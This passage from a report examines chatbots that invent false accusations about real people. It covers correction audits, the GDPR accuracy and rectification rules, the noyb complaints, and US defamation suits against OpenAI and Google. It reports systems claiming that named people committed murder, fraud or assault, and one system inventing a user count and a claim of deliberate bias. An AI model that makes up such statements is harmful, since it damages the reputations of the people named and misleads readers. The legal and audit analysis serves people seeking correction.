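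Published completion rates for correction requests are weak evidence that false statements get corrected. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 75,560, or 98.6 percent, in whole or in part. OpenAI responded in less than 72 hours on average. These figures do not separate requests to correct false answers from requests to correct account details, such as an email address. Many of the requests were probably about accounts, since OpenAI lists failure to verify an account as one reason for denying a request. Requests completed "in part" could also include cases where someone asked for a correction and got a block instead.

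OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, promises less than the 98.6 percent might suggest. It says OpenAI will consider requests to correct false answers based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". A successful request does not remove anything from other websites or search engines.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic run their own models, so a correction by OpenAI does not carry over to their products. Google's form for delisting search results affects only links, not a model's weights. A data protection official contacted Microsoft about Bernklau, and a senator wrote to Google about Gemma, so neither case shows what a private person without such support could expect. A fair comparison would require volunteers to report similar errors to all five companies and publish how long each company took, what it changed and whether the error came back.

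### Testing whether a correction holds

An auditor who has found a false statement should save the original questions and repeat them after the company reports a fix. The auditor should then sort the answers into three groups: those where the correct information has replaced the error, those where the product declines to answer, and those where the error remains. Without the second group, a filter that blocks answers about a name would look like a perfect correction.

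How many times the auditor must repeat a question after a fix depends on how often the false statement appeared before it, using the same calculation as in the original audit. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate has fallen, the auditor needs 14 clean answers in a row if the statement appeared in 20 percent of answers, 59 if it appeared in 5 percent, and about 300 if it appeared in 1 percent. A judge model can search the answers for the known error, with the same human checks as before.

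The auditor should then widen the test:

| What to test | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| The original questions, in new chats | The fix has not taken effect, or works only some of the time |
| Paraphrases, nicknames and misspelled names | The fix depends on the exact wording |
| Other languages and alphabets | A filter or edit covers only one language |
| Search switched on and off | The company fixed the web source but not the weights, or the reverse |
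| The company's other products and its programming interface | The fix is part of one product only |
| Dependent facts, such as the city where the person works | The edit changed one fact and left related ones wrong |
| True facts about the person and questions about namesakes | The fix is too broad |

A correction should count as incomplete if the accusation reappears for even one paraphrase of the question, because a reader who uses that phrasing will see it. Staufer's results show how much this rule matters. Some paraphrases should be as neutral as "Who is John Roe?"

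Even if the false statement no longer appears in English, the auditor should repeat the test in other languages, including the person's own and those of the places where they work or do business. A name can also have several spellings in another alphabet, and a filter may recognize only one of them. The auditor should also test other products, starting with those that use the same model, such as a search summary, a phone assistant or an application built by another firm. The 2024 name blocks worked in ChatGPT but not in OpenAI's programming interface, so a test of ChatGPT alone would have missed the difference.

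A reasonable schedule is to test on the day of the fix, a week later, a month later, and then after every model update. The first week matters because false answers can return quickly, as they did after three days in Bernklau's case. Companies do not announce every change, so a short monthly test of the original questions and a few paraphrases is also worthwhile. If the error returns, the auditor should send the company the earlier request, the date of the fix and the new answers together. Those records can show that the company already knew about the statement, which can matter if the dispute reaches a regulator or court.

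## The right to accurate personal data in Europe

People in Europe have a legal right to accurate data about themselves under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in addition to any form a company chooses to offer for correcting false answers. The regulation has applied in the EU since 2018 and also covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Its rules are easiest to apply to stored records, and authorities have not settled how to apply them to a model that writes a new answer each time.

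### What the law requires

| Provision | What it requires | Difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay | The company may not know which false statements its model will make |
| Article 16, rectification | A person can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement | There may be no stored record to correct |
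| Article 17, erasure | A person can have data deleted on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, with exceptions for freedom of expression and other interests | Blocking an answer leaves the weights unchanged |

A company normally has one month to act on a request, and up to two more if the request is complex. If it refuses, the person can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that authorities can order a correction and impose fines of up to 4 percent of a company's global annual turnover.

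These rights belong to natural persons. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable living person. If a chatbot falsely states that Jane Doe committed fraud, she can rely on the GDPR, but her firm cannot if the chatbot falsely states that it is bankrupt. Companies have to use other laws, like those behind the Munich injunction covered later. A statement about a firm can still be personal data if it also reveals something about a person, as in a claim that the sole owner of Doe Studio hid its debts.

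Some lawyers ask whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen and Meyerdierks, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), think this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. By that test, the GDPR might not cover a detective story that makes a user's friend the murderer at the user's request, but it would cover a false answer to a plain question about who someone is. This makes sense, because there would be nothing to correct under Article 16 if false information could never be personal data.

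### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. A model breaks text into words and parts of words and learns numerical relationships between them. In the commissioner's view, these numbers no longer contain information about any particular person, even if the model can sometimes reproduce a fact from its training text. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar position in 2023 guidance for public bodies, which treated a model as a result of processing personal data rather than as personal data itself.

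If this is right, nobody can use Article 16 or 17 to make a company edit or retrain a model, because the weights contain no personal data to correct or delete. But the Hamburg paper accepts that people can still ask for a chatbot's inputs and outputs to be corrected or erased.

The main problem with the Hamburg argument is that models can reproduce specific facts about specific people. Staufer's tests found memorized facts even about less well-known people. A compressed file also looks like meaningless numbers until a program opens it, yet few people would deny that it contains the original text. The comparison is imperfect, since retrieving facts from a model is much less reliable than opening a file.

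The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a middle position in December 2024, after Ireland pointed out that the authorities had no common position and asked for its view. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects related to the processing* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if anyone is very unlikely to be able to extract personal data about the people in its training data, and users are very unlikely to get such data by asking questions, even by accident. Authorities must decide this case by case, considering every method that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data.

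According to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a summary of the opinion, the EDPB's answer to the argument that weights are only numbers is that they may still be organized in a way that allows identification, even if they mean nothing to a human reader. In a later presentation, the EDPB (2025) said the bar for anonymity is high.

The opinion does not settle how to handle invented facts. Its test concerns data about people whose information the developer used in training, and an invented crime may not have appeared in any training text. Ireland also asked whether training and using a model is lawful, not whether its answers are accurate.

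### Applying the accuracy principle to answers

A person harmed by a false answer may not need to prove that the model's weights contain personal data. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce to coordinate national investigations of ChatGPT, and the taskforce's May 2024 report applied the accuracy principle to the chatbot's answers.

The taskforce accepted that OpenAI processed the data to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to provide accurate facts, and that a system based on probabilities can produce false information. But it pointed out that users are likely to believe the answers, including those about individuals, as The Express Tribune's *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* reported. The accuracy principle therefore still applies, and a company cannot excuse a violation by arguing that compliance is technically impossible.

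The taskforce also found that warning users that ChatGPT can make mistakes is useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). This makes sense when ChatGPT invents a criminal conviction, because readers can't tell from a general warning which sentence is false.

The EDPB's report did not set an acceptable error rate or explain which measures would be enough. The law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* stresses that the EDPB called its views preliminary. They were the views that the national authorities had in common while their investigations were still under way. The report is therefore good evidence of how regulators interpret the law, but it is not a ruling against OpenAI.

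### The complaint over a birth date

In April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him, and when he asked OpenAI to stop this, the company said it could not. The complaint also accused OpenAI of failing to disclose which data had led to the wrong date and where that data came from.

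OpenAI argued that it could not correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts, according to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It also argued that a block would affect all the information about him.

The Austrian authority tried to settle the case in May 2024. In June, OpenAI sent Schrems a reply about the data it held on him, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September, the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone to handle, and by January 2025 the case had reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission. That is the last entry in the log on noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which still listed the case as pending in December 2025. noyb's annual report lists no decision in the case among its updates on older cases.

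### Whether a filter counts as rectification

OpenAI's best argument is that Article 5(1)(d) lets a company erase inaccurate data instead of correcting it. If Hamburg is right that the personal data exist only in the answers, a filter that reliably blocks the wrong date leaves no inaccurate data behind.

EU law already provides a similar remedy for search results. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a search engine must delist a page about a person if that person provides enough evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate, and that they do not need a court judgment first. A comparable rule for chatbots would help people who can disprove an accusation but cannot afford a lawsuit.

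Article 16 gives people a right to correction, which is different from erasure. If ChatGPT no longer gives any date of birth for Schrems, the wrong date is gone but has not been replaced with the right one. The taskforce noted that OpenAI suggests erasure to users when correction is not technically feasible. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* concludes that people apparently cannot get false information corrected but can stop ChatGPT from generating it again.

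noyb objects that the false information remains in the system after a block. That objection is strong if the model learned the error from its training text. It is weaker if the model guessed, because then the system may never have contained the false date in any form that OpenAI could find and delete.

A filter is therefore better understood as erasure than as rectification, and only if it withstands the repeated and reworded questions described in the previous section. A filter combined with correct information, from a web search or an added note, comes closer to rectification. Article 16 already lets people complete their data with a supplementary statement, which resembles such a note. A sentence explaining that Martin Bernklau reported on the trials would help him more than a block on his name. Canada's federal regulator accepted OpenAI's use of searches together with its other safeguards,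 but under Canadian law, so European authorities may decide differently.

### The complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who is not publicly known and has never been accused of a crime. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), when he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that two boys, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had convicted Holmen, their father, of murdering them. It added that he had tried to kill his third son and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

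Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. These details made it easier for a reader to connect the story with him. They may also indicate that the model learned something about him in training, which would matter under the EDPB's test for anonymity. But this is weak evidence, because Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and the model could have produced the other details by chance.

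Holmen complained to OpenAI, which sent him a standard reply. On March 20, 2025, noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority, asking it to:

- order OpenAI to delete the false output
- order OpenAI to train the model further, so that it gives accurate results about him
- restrict the processing of his data during the investigation
- consider a fine.

OpenAI could meet some of these requests more easily than others. The saved conversation is an ordinary stored record, so the company can delete it regardless of how the law treats model weights. Further training is much less certain to work. In practice, a temporary restriction could mean blocking his name.

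By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reported that noyb pursued the case even though OpenAI had updated the model. If the answer improved only because ChatGPT now looks Holmen up, the error could return when search is off or finds nothing about him, which is a practical reason to pursue the case.

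OpenAI warned in its terms that answers may not accurately reflect real people. A company can admit that errors are possible and still take reasonable steps against them, so noyb went too far in treating the warning as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. It matters more whether OpenAI did enough before and after Holmen complained, and a standard reply is little evidence that it did.

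noyb also tried to keep the case in Norway. The authority in the country of a company's main European office usually leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI has an office in Dublin. noyb argued that this office mainly handled sales and had no real power over the model, and it filed the complaint only against the American company. The case went to Ireland anyway, and by June 2025 the Irish commission was the lead authority. noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

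### Other decisions and changes to the law

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company said it would appeal. The announced grounds were the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and missing age checks. The fine therefore did not settle what a company must do after its chatbot makes a false statement about someone, which is the question in Holmen's case.

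The position of Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters most because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The commission's report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimization, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or rectification. The report covers voluntary work with companies rather than complaints, so it does not indicate how the commission will decide the noyb cases.

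An EU regulation adopted in late 2025 gives authorities 15 months to investigate a typical cross-border data protection case and up to 12 more for the most complex ones. It starts to apply in April 2027. Deadlines matter for complaints about false statements because a company may replace its model several times before an authority decides, and by then the original error may be impossible to reproduce.

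The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR itself in its Digital Omnibus package. In its annual report, noyb objects that the package would alter core principles, including the definition of personal data. A narrower definition could strengthen the argument that model weights fall outside the GDPR. It should matter less for an answer like the one Holmen received, which gave his full name and home town.

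Ireland later made its own proposal to the other member states while it held the presidency of the EU Council. noyb, which criticized a leaked copy, said the proposal would put AI companies' interest in profit ahead of people's fundamental rights. noyb campaigns against the changes, so its summary is not neutral. Even with stronger grounds for using personal data in training, a company would still have to deal with inaccurate answers unless lawmakers also weakened the accuracy principle.

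### Whether accuracy rules fit generated text

A date of birth in a database is either right or wrong. A chatbot, however, might give the right date in 99 answers and a wrong one in the next, so it is hard to say whether its data about the person are accurate. No company could offer a chatbot that answers questions about people if the law required every answer to be correct.

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that accuracy in law often means agreement with a fixed and current reference. They say that comparing generated text with such a reference can miss other ways it misleads, such as oversimplifying, flattering the user or suggesting a consensus that does not exist. They also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which people trust a more accurate system too much and stop checking it.

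The accuracy principle is more flexible than the comparison with a database suggests, because it requires reasonable steps, judged by the purpose of the processing, rather than perfect answers. An authority could ask how often a false statement appears, whether the company tested its fix, and whether the model could have abstained. Li and colleagues mention that the Swedish authority links the principle to measures including retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. They want regulators to add other protections, such as clearer signs of uncertainty, but do not oppose better accuracy.

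Their objection applies least to the most harmful statements about people. ChatGPT's claim that a court convicted Holmen of murder is either true or false, even if ChatGPT produced it by chance. The objection applies more to judgments of someone's character.

Checking each claim separately can miss omissions, such as an arrest mentioned without the later acquittal. Article 16 also gives people the right to have incomplete data completed.

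## Defamation claims in United States courts

European data protection rules cover living people and center on correcting the data. In a US defamation lawsuit, a company can also win money for damage to its reputation, but the plaintiff has to prove more than that the statement was false. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have awarded damages over a chatbot's false statement. OpenAI won one of the first cases in 2025, and in 2026 two judges let lawsuits against Google go ahead, one only in part.

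### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer of Jane Doe, the invented architect, that a court convicted her of fraud. To win a lawsuit against the company, she would have to prove five things:

| Element | What it means | Difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| False and damaging statement of fact | The statement is untrue and would lower her reputation | A warning about errors may suggest that the answer is not a statement of fact |
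| About the plaintiff | Readers would connect it with her | The answer may mix her up with a namesake |
| Publication | Someone other than her received it | She cannot see what the chatbot tells other users |
| Fault | The company was at least careless | No person chose the words |
| Harm | She lost work, standing or peace of mind | Customers who leave seldom explain why |

A defamation claim over an insult such as Llama 3's "I hate Kevin Roose" would fail at the first element, because the insult contains no statement of fact that a court could find false.

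States differ on what harm a plaintiff must prove. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge explained that plaintiffs in her state need not prove a specific financial loss for certain kinds of damaging statement (Adams, 2026). Tennessee courts do not presume harm, but evidence of emotional distress can be enough.

The degree of fault that a plaintiff must prove depends on whether they are a private person or a public figure. A private person usually has to show only negligence, meaning that the defendant did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court laid down this rule in 1964, and despite its name it doesn't require spite. The proof of actual malice also has to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Someone can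 be a public figure on one subject and a private person on others.

### A statement with no human author

A plaintiff who must prove actual malice has to show that the people responsible for the publication knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A court can examine what the writer of a false article believed, but when a chatbot writes the statement, the court has to look at people in the company instead. Employees rarely know about an answer before a user reads it, so actual malice is hard to prove for the first false answer about someone.

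OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT's answers are not published. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes the argument, which relies on terms of use that make users the owners of the answers they receive and responsible for them. On this view, ChatGPT is only a private drafting tool. That description fits a user who asks for help with a letter better than one who asks who Jane Doe is, because the second user is the audience for the answer. In January 2024, a Georgia court declined to dismiss the lawsuit against OpenAI at that early stage.

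Another possible defense is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. Because of this law, a person generally can't sue a search engine for linking to a defamatory page. The protection does not cover information that a company helped to create. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

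The argument that Section 230 does not protect AI companies is strongest when a model invents an accusation, because nobody else provided it. A company has a better defense when an AI Overview copies a false sentence from a web page. When a summary combines two accurate pages into one false statement, the falsehood is new even though the words may come from others. The decision for OpenAI did not rest on Section 230, and Google did not invoke it in its motion to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit, so neither ruling settles how far Section 230 protects AI companies. A Munich court treated an AI Overview as an independent answer rather than a list of search results, in a case covered in the next section.

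### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who did not believe the answer

Mark Walters hosts two national radio programs about gun rights. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group that both men had ties to. ChatGPT wrongly said the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from the foundation. Riehl was suspicious and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

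In May 2025 Judge Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a decision without a trial when the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury to resolve. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, stresses that the judge had three independent reasons. Walters would therefore have lost even if the judge had been wrong about two of them.

The first reason was that the answer did not communicate a fact to its reader. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and knew that the version he was using had data only from before the lawsuit began. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the accusation without checking it. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that Riehl admitted he had not believed it.

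This reasoning depends on Riehl's knowledge of how the model worked and his earlier experience of false answers. A homeowner who sees an AI summary above the search results may know nothing about training data and may never have received a false answer before. Goldman, a law professor, points out that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if a company's warnings alone were enough to defeat a claim.

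The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. His lawyer argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. According to the ABA Journal, an expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not rebut this. Goldman sees a problem with judging care by industry practice, because a company of OpenAI's size largely sets that practice and smaller companies may struggle to match it.

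Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, because his program reaches 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment, so he had to prove actual malice as well. According to an analysis by the think tank AEI, he would have needed evidence that someone at OpenAI had a way of knowing that this particular answer would probably be false. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes was not enough.

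The third reason was that Walters had suffered no harm that the court could compensate. He conceded that he had lost nothing. He could not get punitive damages, partly because he had never made the required request for a retraction. Presumed damages would also have required actual malice, because the accusation concerned a matter of public interest.

The decision is therefore a weak guide to cases in which a reader believed the answer, the plaintiff lost a customer, and the company ignored a complaint. It also came from a trial court in one state, so courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

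### What can change after a complaint

A complaint can supply the evidence of fault that Walters lacked. Suppose Jane Doe writes to the company, quotes the chatbot's false statement that she was convicted, and attaches the judgment, which names another defendant. A month later the chatbot gives a customer the same false answer. The company can no longer argue that nobody there could have known about it. If its staff read the letter and could have blocked the statement but did nothing, Doe can argue that they recklessly disregarded the truth. As a private person she would need to show only negligence, but the letter would help with that too.

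This theory of liability after notice has the advantage that a company doesn't have to pay for every error, only for those it knew about and didn't deal with reasonably. But a complaint about one accusation isn't notice of a different false one that the company's model may generate later. A bare denial is also weaker notice than a court record. And if the company adds a filter that stops most versions of the statement but misses a paraphrase, the failure looks more like an imperfect repair than recklessness.

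Liability after notice would also give companies a reason to block whole names, with the side effects described earlier. People could use complaints to suppress true statements, because a company that cannot investigate the facts may find it cheaper to comply.

### Starbuck v. Google: what the judge decided

Robby Starbuck is a filmmaker and conservative activist in Tennessee. In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss his lawsuit against Google, before hearing any evidence. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether he could possibly win, not whether he probably would. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Adams expressly took no position on whether such claims are viable in general.

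According to Starbuck's complaint, he learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google, its chief executive and a senior scientist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, and Starbuck complained publicly again. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and its legal department received both letters.

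His lawsuit concerns 22 later answers, given between August 14 and October 17. They included claims that he had committed sexual assault, had a criminal record and had shot a man. He alleges that Google's AI invented these claims and the sources for them. Google does not contend that any of the claims are true.

#### Publication and the figure of 2,843,917

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 answers. It also argued that he had deliberately misused the tools to make them hallucinate, and that he could not name "a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

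Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received the answers. He also described two people who approached him in 2025 about answers they had received from Google's AI, one about assault allegations and the other about the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. He further alleged that the AI had generated a response stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users.

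Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this one answer from a system that he said constantly made things up about him. Adams replied that the answer was at least possible, because the system might keep track of its users, might have counted correctly, and might have given the figure without manipulation by Starbuck. If 2.8 million people had received some falsehood about him, she could infer that some of them had received the 22 statements in the lawsuit.

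The figure is poor evidence. A language model's weights contain no record of other people's conversations, so the model could give a real count only if Google had connected it to one. Without that connection, any exact number it gives is invented. Google's records could settle the matter. Adams warned that publication might be difficult to prove later, and Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that they would probably have to find and question the two people who had approached him.

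Google relied on the Walters decision, but Adams distinguished it. Under Delaware law, the test is whether a recipient would understand the statement as damaging, and the plaintiff need not prove that the recipient believed it. Cason had also decided Walters after the two sides exchanged evidence about what Riehl knew and which warnings he saw. Starbuck did not mention any warnings in his complaint, and Adams declined to assume what Google had shown to whom.

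#### Malice and the letters to Google

Both sides agreed for this motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. Adams found several allegations sufficient for the case to continue. One is a second supposed admission, in which Google's AI described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. She called the theory sensational but would not reject it without evidence. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she thought it too early to rule out that the system could examine its own programming. This supposed admission has the same weakness as the user count, because a model's account of why its developers built it as they did may only follow the question's suggestion.

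The letters are a stronger basis, because they reached Google before all 22 answers. Adams had not seen them and did not know which statements they covered. She reasoned that they might have described the same accusations and might have reached the people responsible for Google's AI, who might have been able to act but chosen not to. Starbuck will have evidence of actual malice if he can prove all of that, but the letters will help him much less if they complained about something else.

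Google also argued that notice to its lawyers was not notice to its engineers. Adams was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing AI answers, because managing such products is a team effort and few courts have considered the question. She also gave some weight to the posts from 2023 and 2024, although they concerned Bard and different statements, because Google had combined Bard with Gemini.

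#### Harm

Google wanted Tennessee law to apply because courts there do not presume damages. Adams found that the complaint would survive under either state's law, so she did not need to choose between the two. Starbuck had described death threats and specific fears of an attack on himself or his family, and emotional distress counts as harm in Tennessee.

The result may not carry over to other courts. In federal court, a plaintiff has to show that a claim is plausible, while Delaware requires only that it be possible. An allegation as doubtful as the one about 2,843,917 users might fail in federal court.

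### Wolf River Electric v. Google: an invented lawsuit and lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has the kind of evidence of harm that Walters lacked. Its complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) reproduces several Google summaries. Employees found one on or around September 2, 2024, that falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices.

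The summary cited four pages. Two were the attorney general's announcement of a real lawsuit in 2022, which listed ten parties, and a local news article about that lawsuit. According to the complaint, neither mentioned Wolf River. The other two, a customer review and a newspaper article about hidden fees for solar panels, did not report a state lawsuit against the company.

In its complaint, Wolf River does not deny that the newspaper article mentioned the company. If the article did mention it, the summary may have merged a company named in one article about solar sales with the defendants in another. Summaries from different searches also dated the lawsuit to 2022 and to March 2024, and one implied that Wolf River was among companies that had agreed to court judgments. These contradictions support the company's case that the lawsuit was invented.

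The searches reproduced in the complaint contained words such as "lawsuit" or "sued", so an auditor would classify them as accusatory. But Google's search box suggested such phrases when someone typed the company's name. This weakens any objection that only a hostile or unusual search would bring up the accusation, though it doesn't show how many people followed the suggestions.

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed cancellations in late 2024, and that former customers said they had canceled after reading about the supposed lawsuit on Google. The complaint describes one customer who ended a $150,000 contract on March 5, 2025, even after the chief executive explained that the information was false. Such a customer could provide evidence of publication, belief and harm.

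The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have lost real business. If a court agrees that Wolf River is not a public figure, the company will not have to prove that anyone at Google knew the statement was false. Four of its officers are also plaintiffs because some of the summaries named them, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*.

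The amount of harm will still be in dispute. Wolf River wrote to Google in March 2025 that it had lost $24.7 million the year before, and by June it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. A lost contract is good evidence that someone believed the summary, but the company would have to show how much of its other losses came from the summary rather than from competition, prices or genuine complaints.

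The main ruling so far concerns only which court should hear the case. Google tried to move it from state to federal court, but waited 87 days after receiving the March letter, past the 30-day limit. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota court without deciding whether Google had defamed anyone.

### Keene v. Google: false statements that came back

James Keene's case is a clearer test of liability after notice, because he alleges that Google apologized to him and then repeated one of the errors a year later. Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. This account comes from *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a blog that reports on AI lawsuits.

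Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google stated that he was serving a life sentence, and later that it was for the murders of three women. One answer cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but according to Keene the article did not mention it. The series is about his attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison, so it is plausible that the system confused him with the suspect, much as Copilot confused Martin Bernklau with the defendants he wrote about.

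Keene complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after June 27. He alleges that Google apologized privately and blamed an unknown error in its AI. Yet on June 15, 2026, an AI Overview again stated that he was serving a life sentence.

Google argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact, because the overviews carry warnings. It also made this argument to a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). In September, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of Keene's case proceed and found that the two sides still disputed whether a warning had appeared. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene must prove actual malice.

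On October 14 Keene filed an amended complaint adding the June statement about a life sentence and other statements from as late as September 28, 2026. Some of these additions may be harder to win on. One overview called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and another mentioned a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene denies the weapons and the "kingpin" label, but Bot Mutiny mentions no denial of a drug conviction. US courts generally ask whether the gist of a statement is true, so a mostly accurate account with a wrong detail may not count as false. Keene's 2025 complaints also predate these newer accusations and may not have alerted Google to them.

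Keene's amended complaint names people who saw the same or similar results, which is more than Google says Starbuck has provided. It asks for at least $2.5 million in one place and apparently $250 million in another. No court has found that Google owes Keene anything.

### Two cases that did not test the law

Starbuck had earlier sued Meta in Delaware over statements by its AI, as Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) describes. They settled in August 2025. In Battle v. Microsoft, an aerospace educator sued because Bing had confused him with a convicted man who had almost the same name. A federal judge sent the case to private arbitration in 2024. Neither case produced a ruling on whether an AI answer can be defamatory.

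### What an audit can prove in court

An audit is most useful for proving that a product made a statement, that the statement was false and that the company knew about it. To prove that the product made the statement, the auditor needs the complete saved answer with its date and settings. To prove that it was false, the auditor needs the evidence used to check the claim, such as a court record that names another defendant. The log should also contain a screenshot, because the judges in both the Starbuck and Keene cases found they could not yet tell which warnings users had seen. A warning visible only after scrolling or clicking may count for less than one next to the accusation.

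A company will probably argue that the plaintiff manipulated the model into giving the answer, which is hard to argue if the question was neutral, such as "Who is Jane Doe?" The auditor should hand over every prompt and every answer, including answers that contain no false claims, because presenting only the worst results would support the company's objection.

A complaint to the company that is meant to prove notice should quote the exact statement, include the evidence against it and ask for a correction or retraction. The sender should keep proof of delivery. Adams had to guess what Starbuck's letters contained, and Walters lost any chance of punitive damages partly because he had never asked for a retraction. If the same neutral questions still bring up the accusation a month after the complaint, the two sets of logs show that the company had the information and that the error continued.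 They do not show who in the company read the complaint or what that person could have done about it.

An audit could also help a plaintiff show negligence. Walters lost partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable company would do. An auditor could put the same questions to several comparable products. If only the defendant's product produces the false claim about a conviction, or if a simple filter stops it without blocking accurate answers, the plaintiff has a point of comparison for the company's conduct. An expert would still have to explain why the comparison is fair.

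The auditor's own questions are much weaker evidence of publication, because they show what the product could output to a stranger but not that any stranger received it. An auditor hired by the plaintiff also expects the answer to be false, so a court that follows the reasoning in Walters could conclude that no reasonable person in the auditor's position would have believed it.

A measured rate is more useful to a plaintiff who can combine it with the company's records. Suppose the accusation appears in 2 percent of neutral runs, and the records show that 1,000 other people asked the same question during that period. About 20 of them would have seen the accusation, and the chance that none did is practically zero (0.98¹⁰⁰⁰). If only 50 people asked, there is a 36 percent chance that nobody saw it. These calculations assume independent answers from the same version of the product.

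Even a reliable estimate of how many people read an accusation does not show that any of them believed it or acted on it. To show that, the plaintiff needs witnesses who can remember why they acted, such as a customer who canceled a contract or a promoter who withdrew an invitation. An affected person should ask these witnesses early to save what they saw.

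## Court rulings outside the United States

German courts have gone further than American ones in holding companies responsible for what their AI systems write. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I banned Google from repeating a list of statements that AI Overviews had displayed about two publishers. The publishers did not have to prove that Google had been careless or that they had lost money. Four days later, a Berlin court took the opposite view of the same product in a trademark case, so German law is not settled either.

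### What the AI Overviews stated

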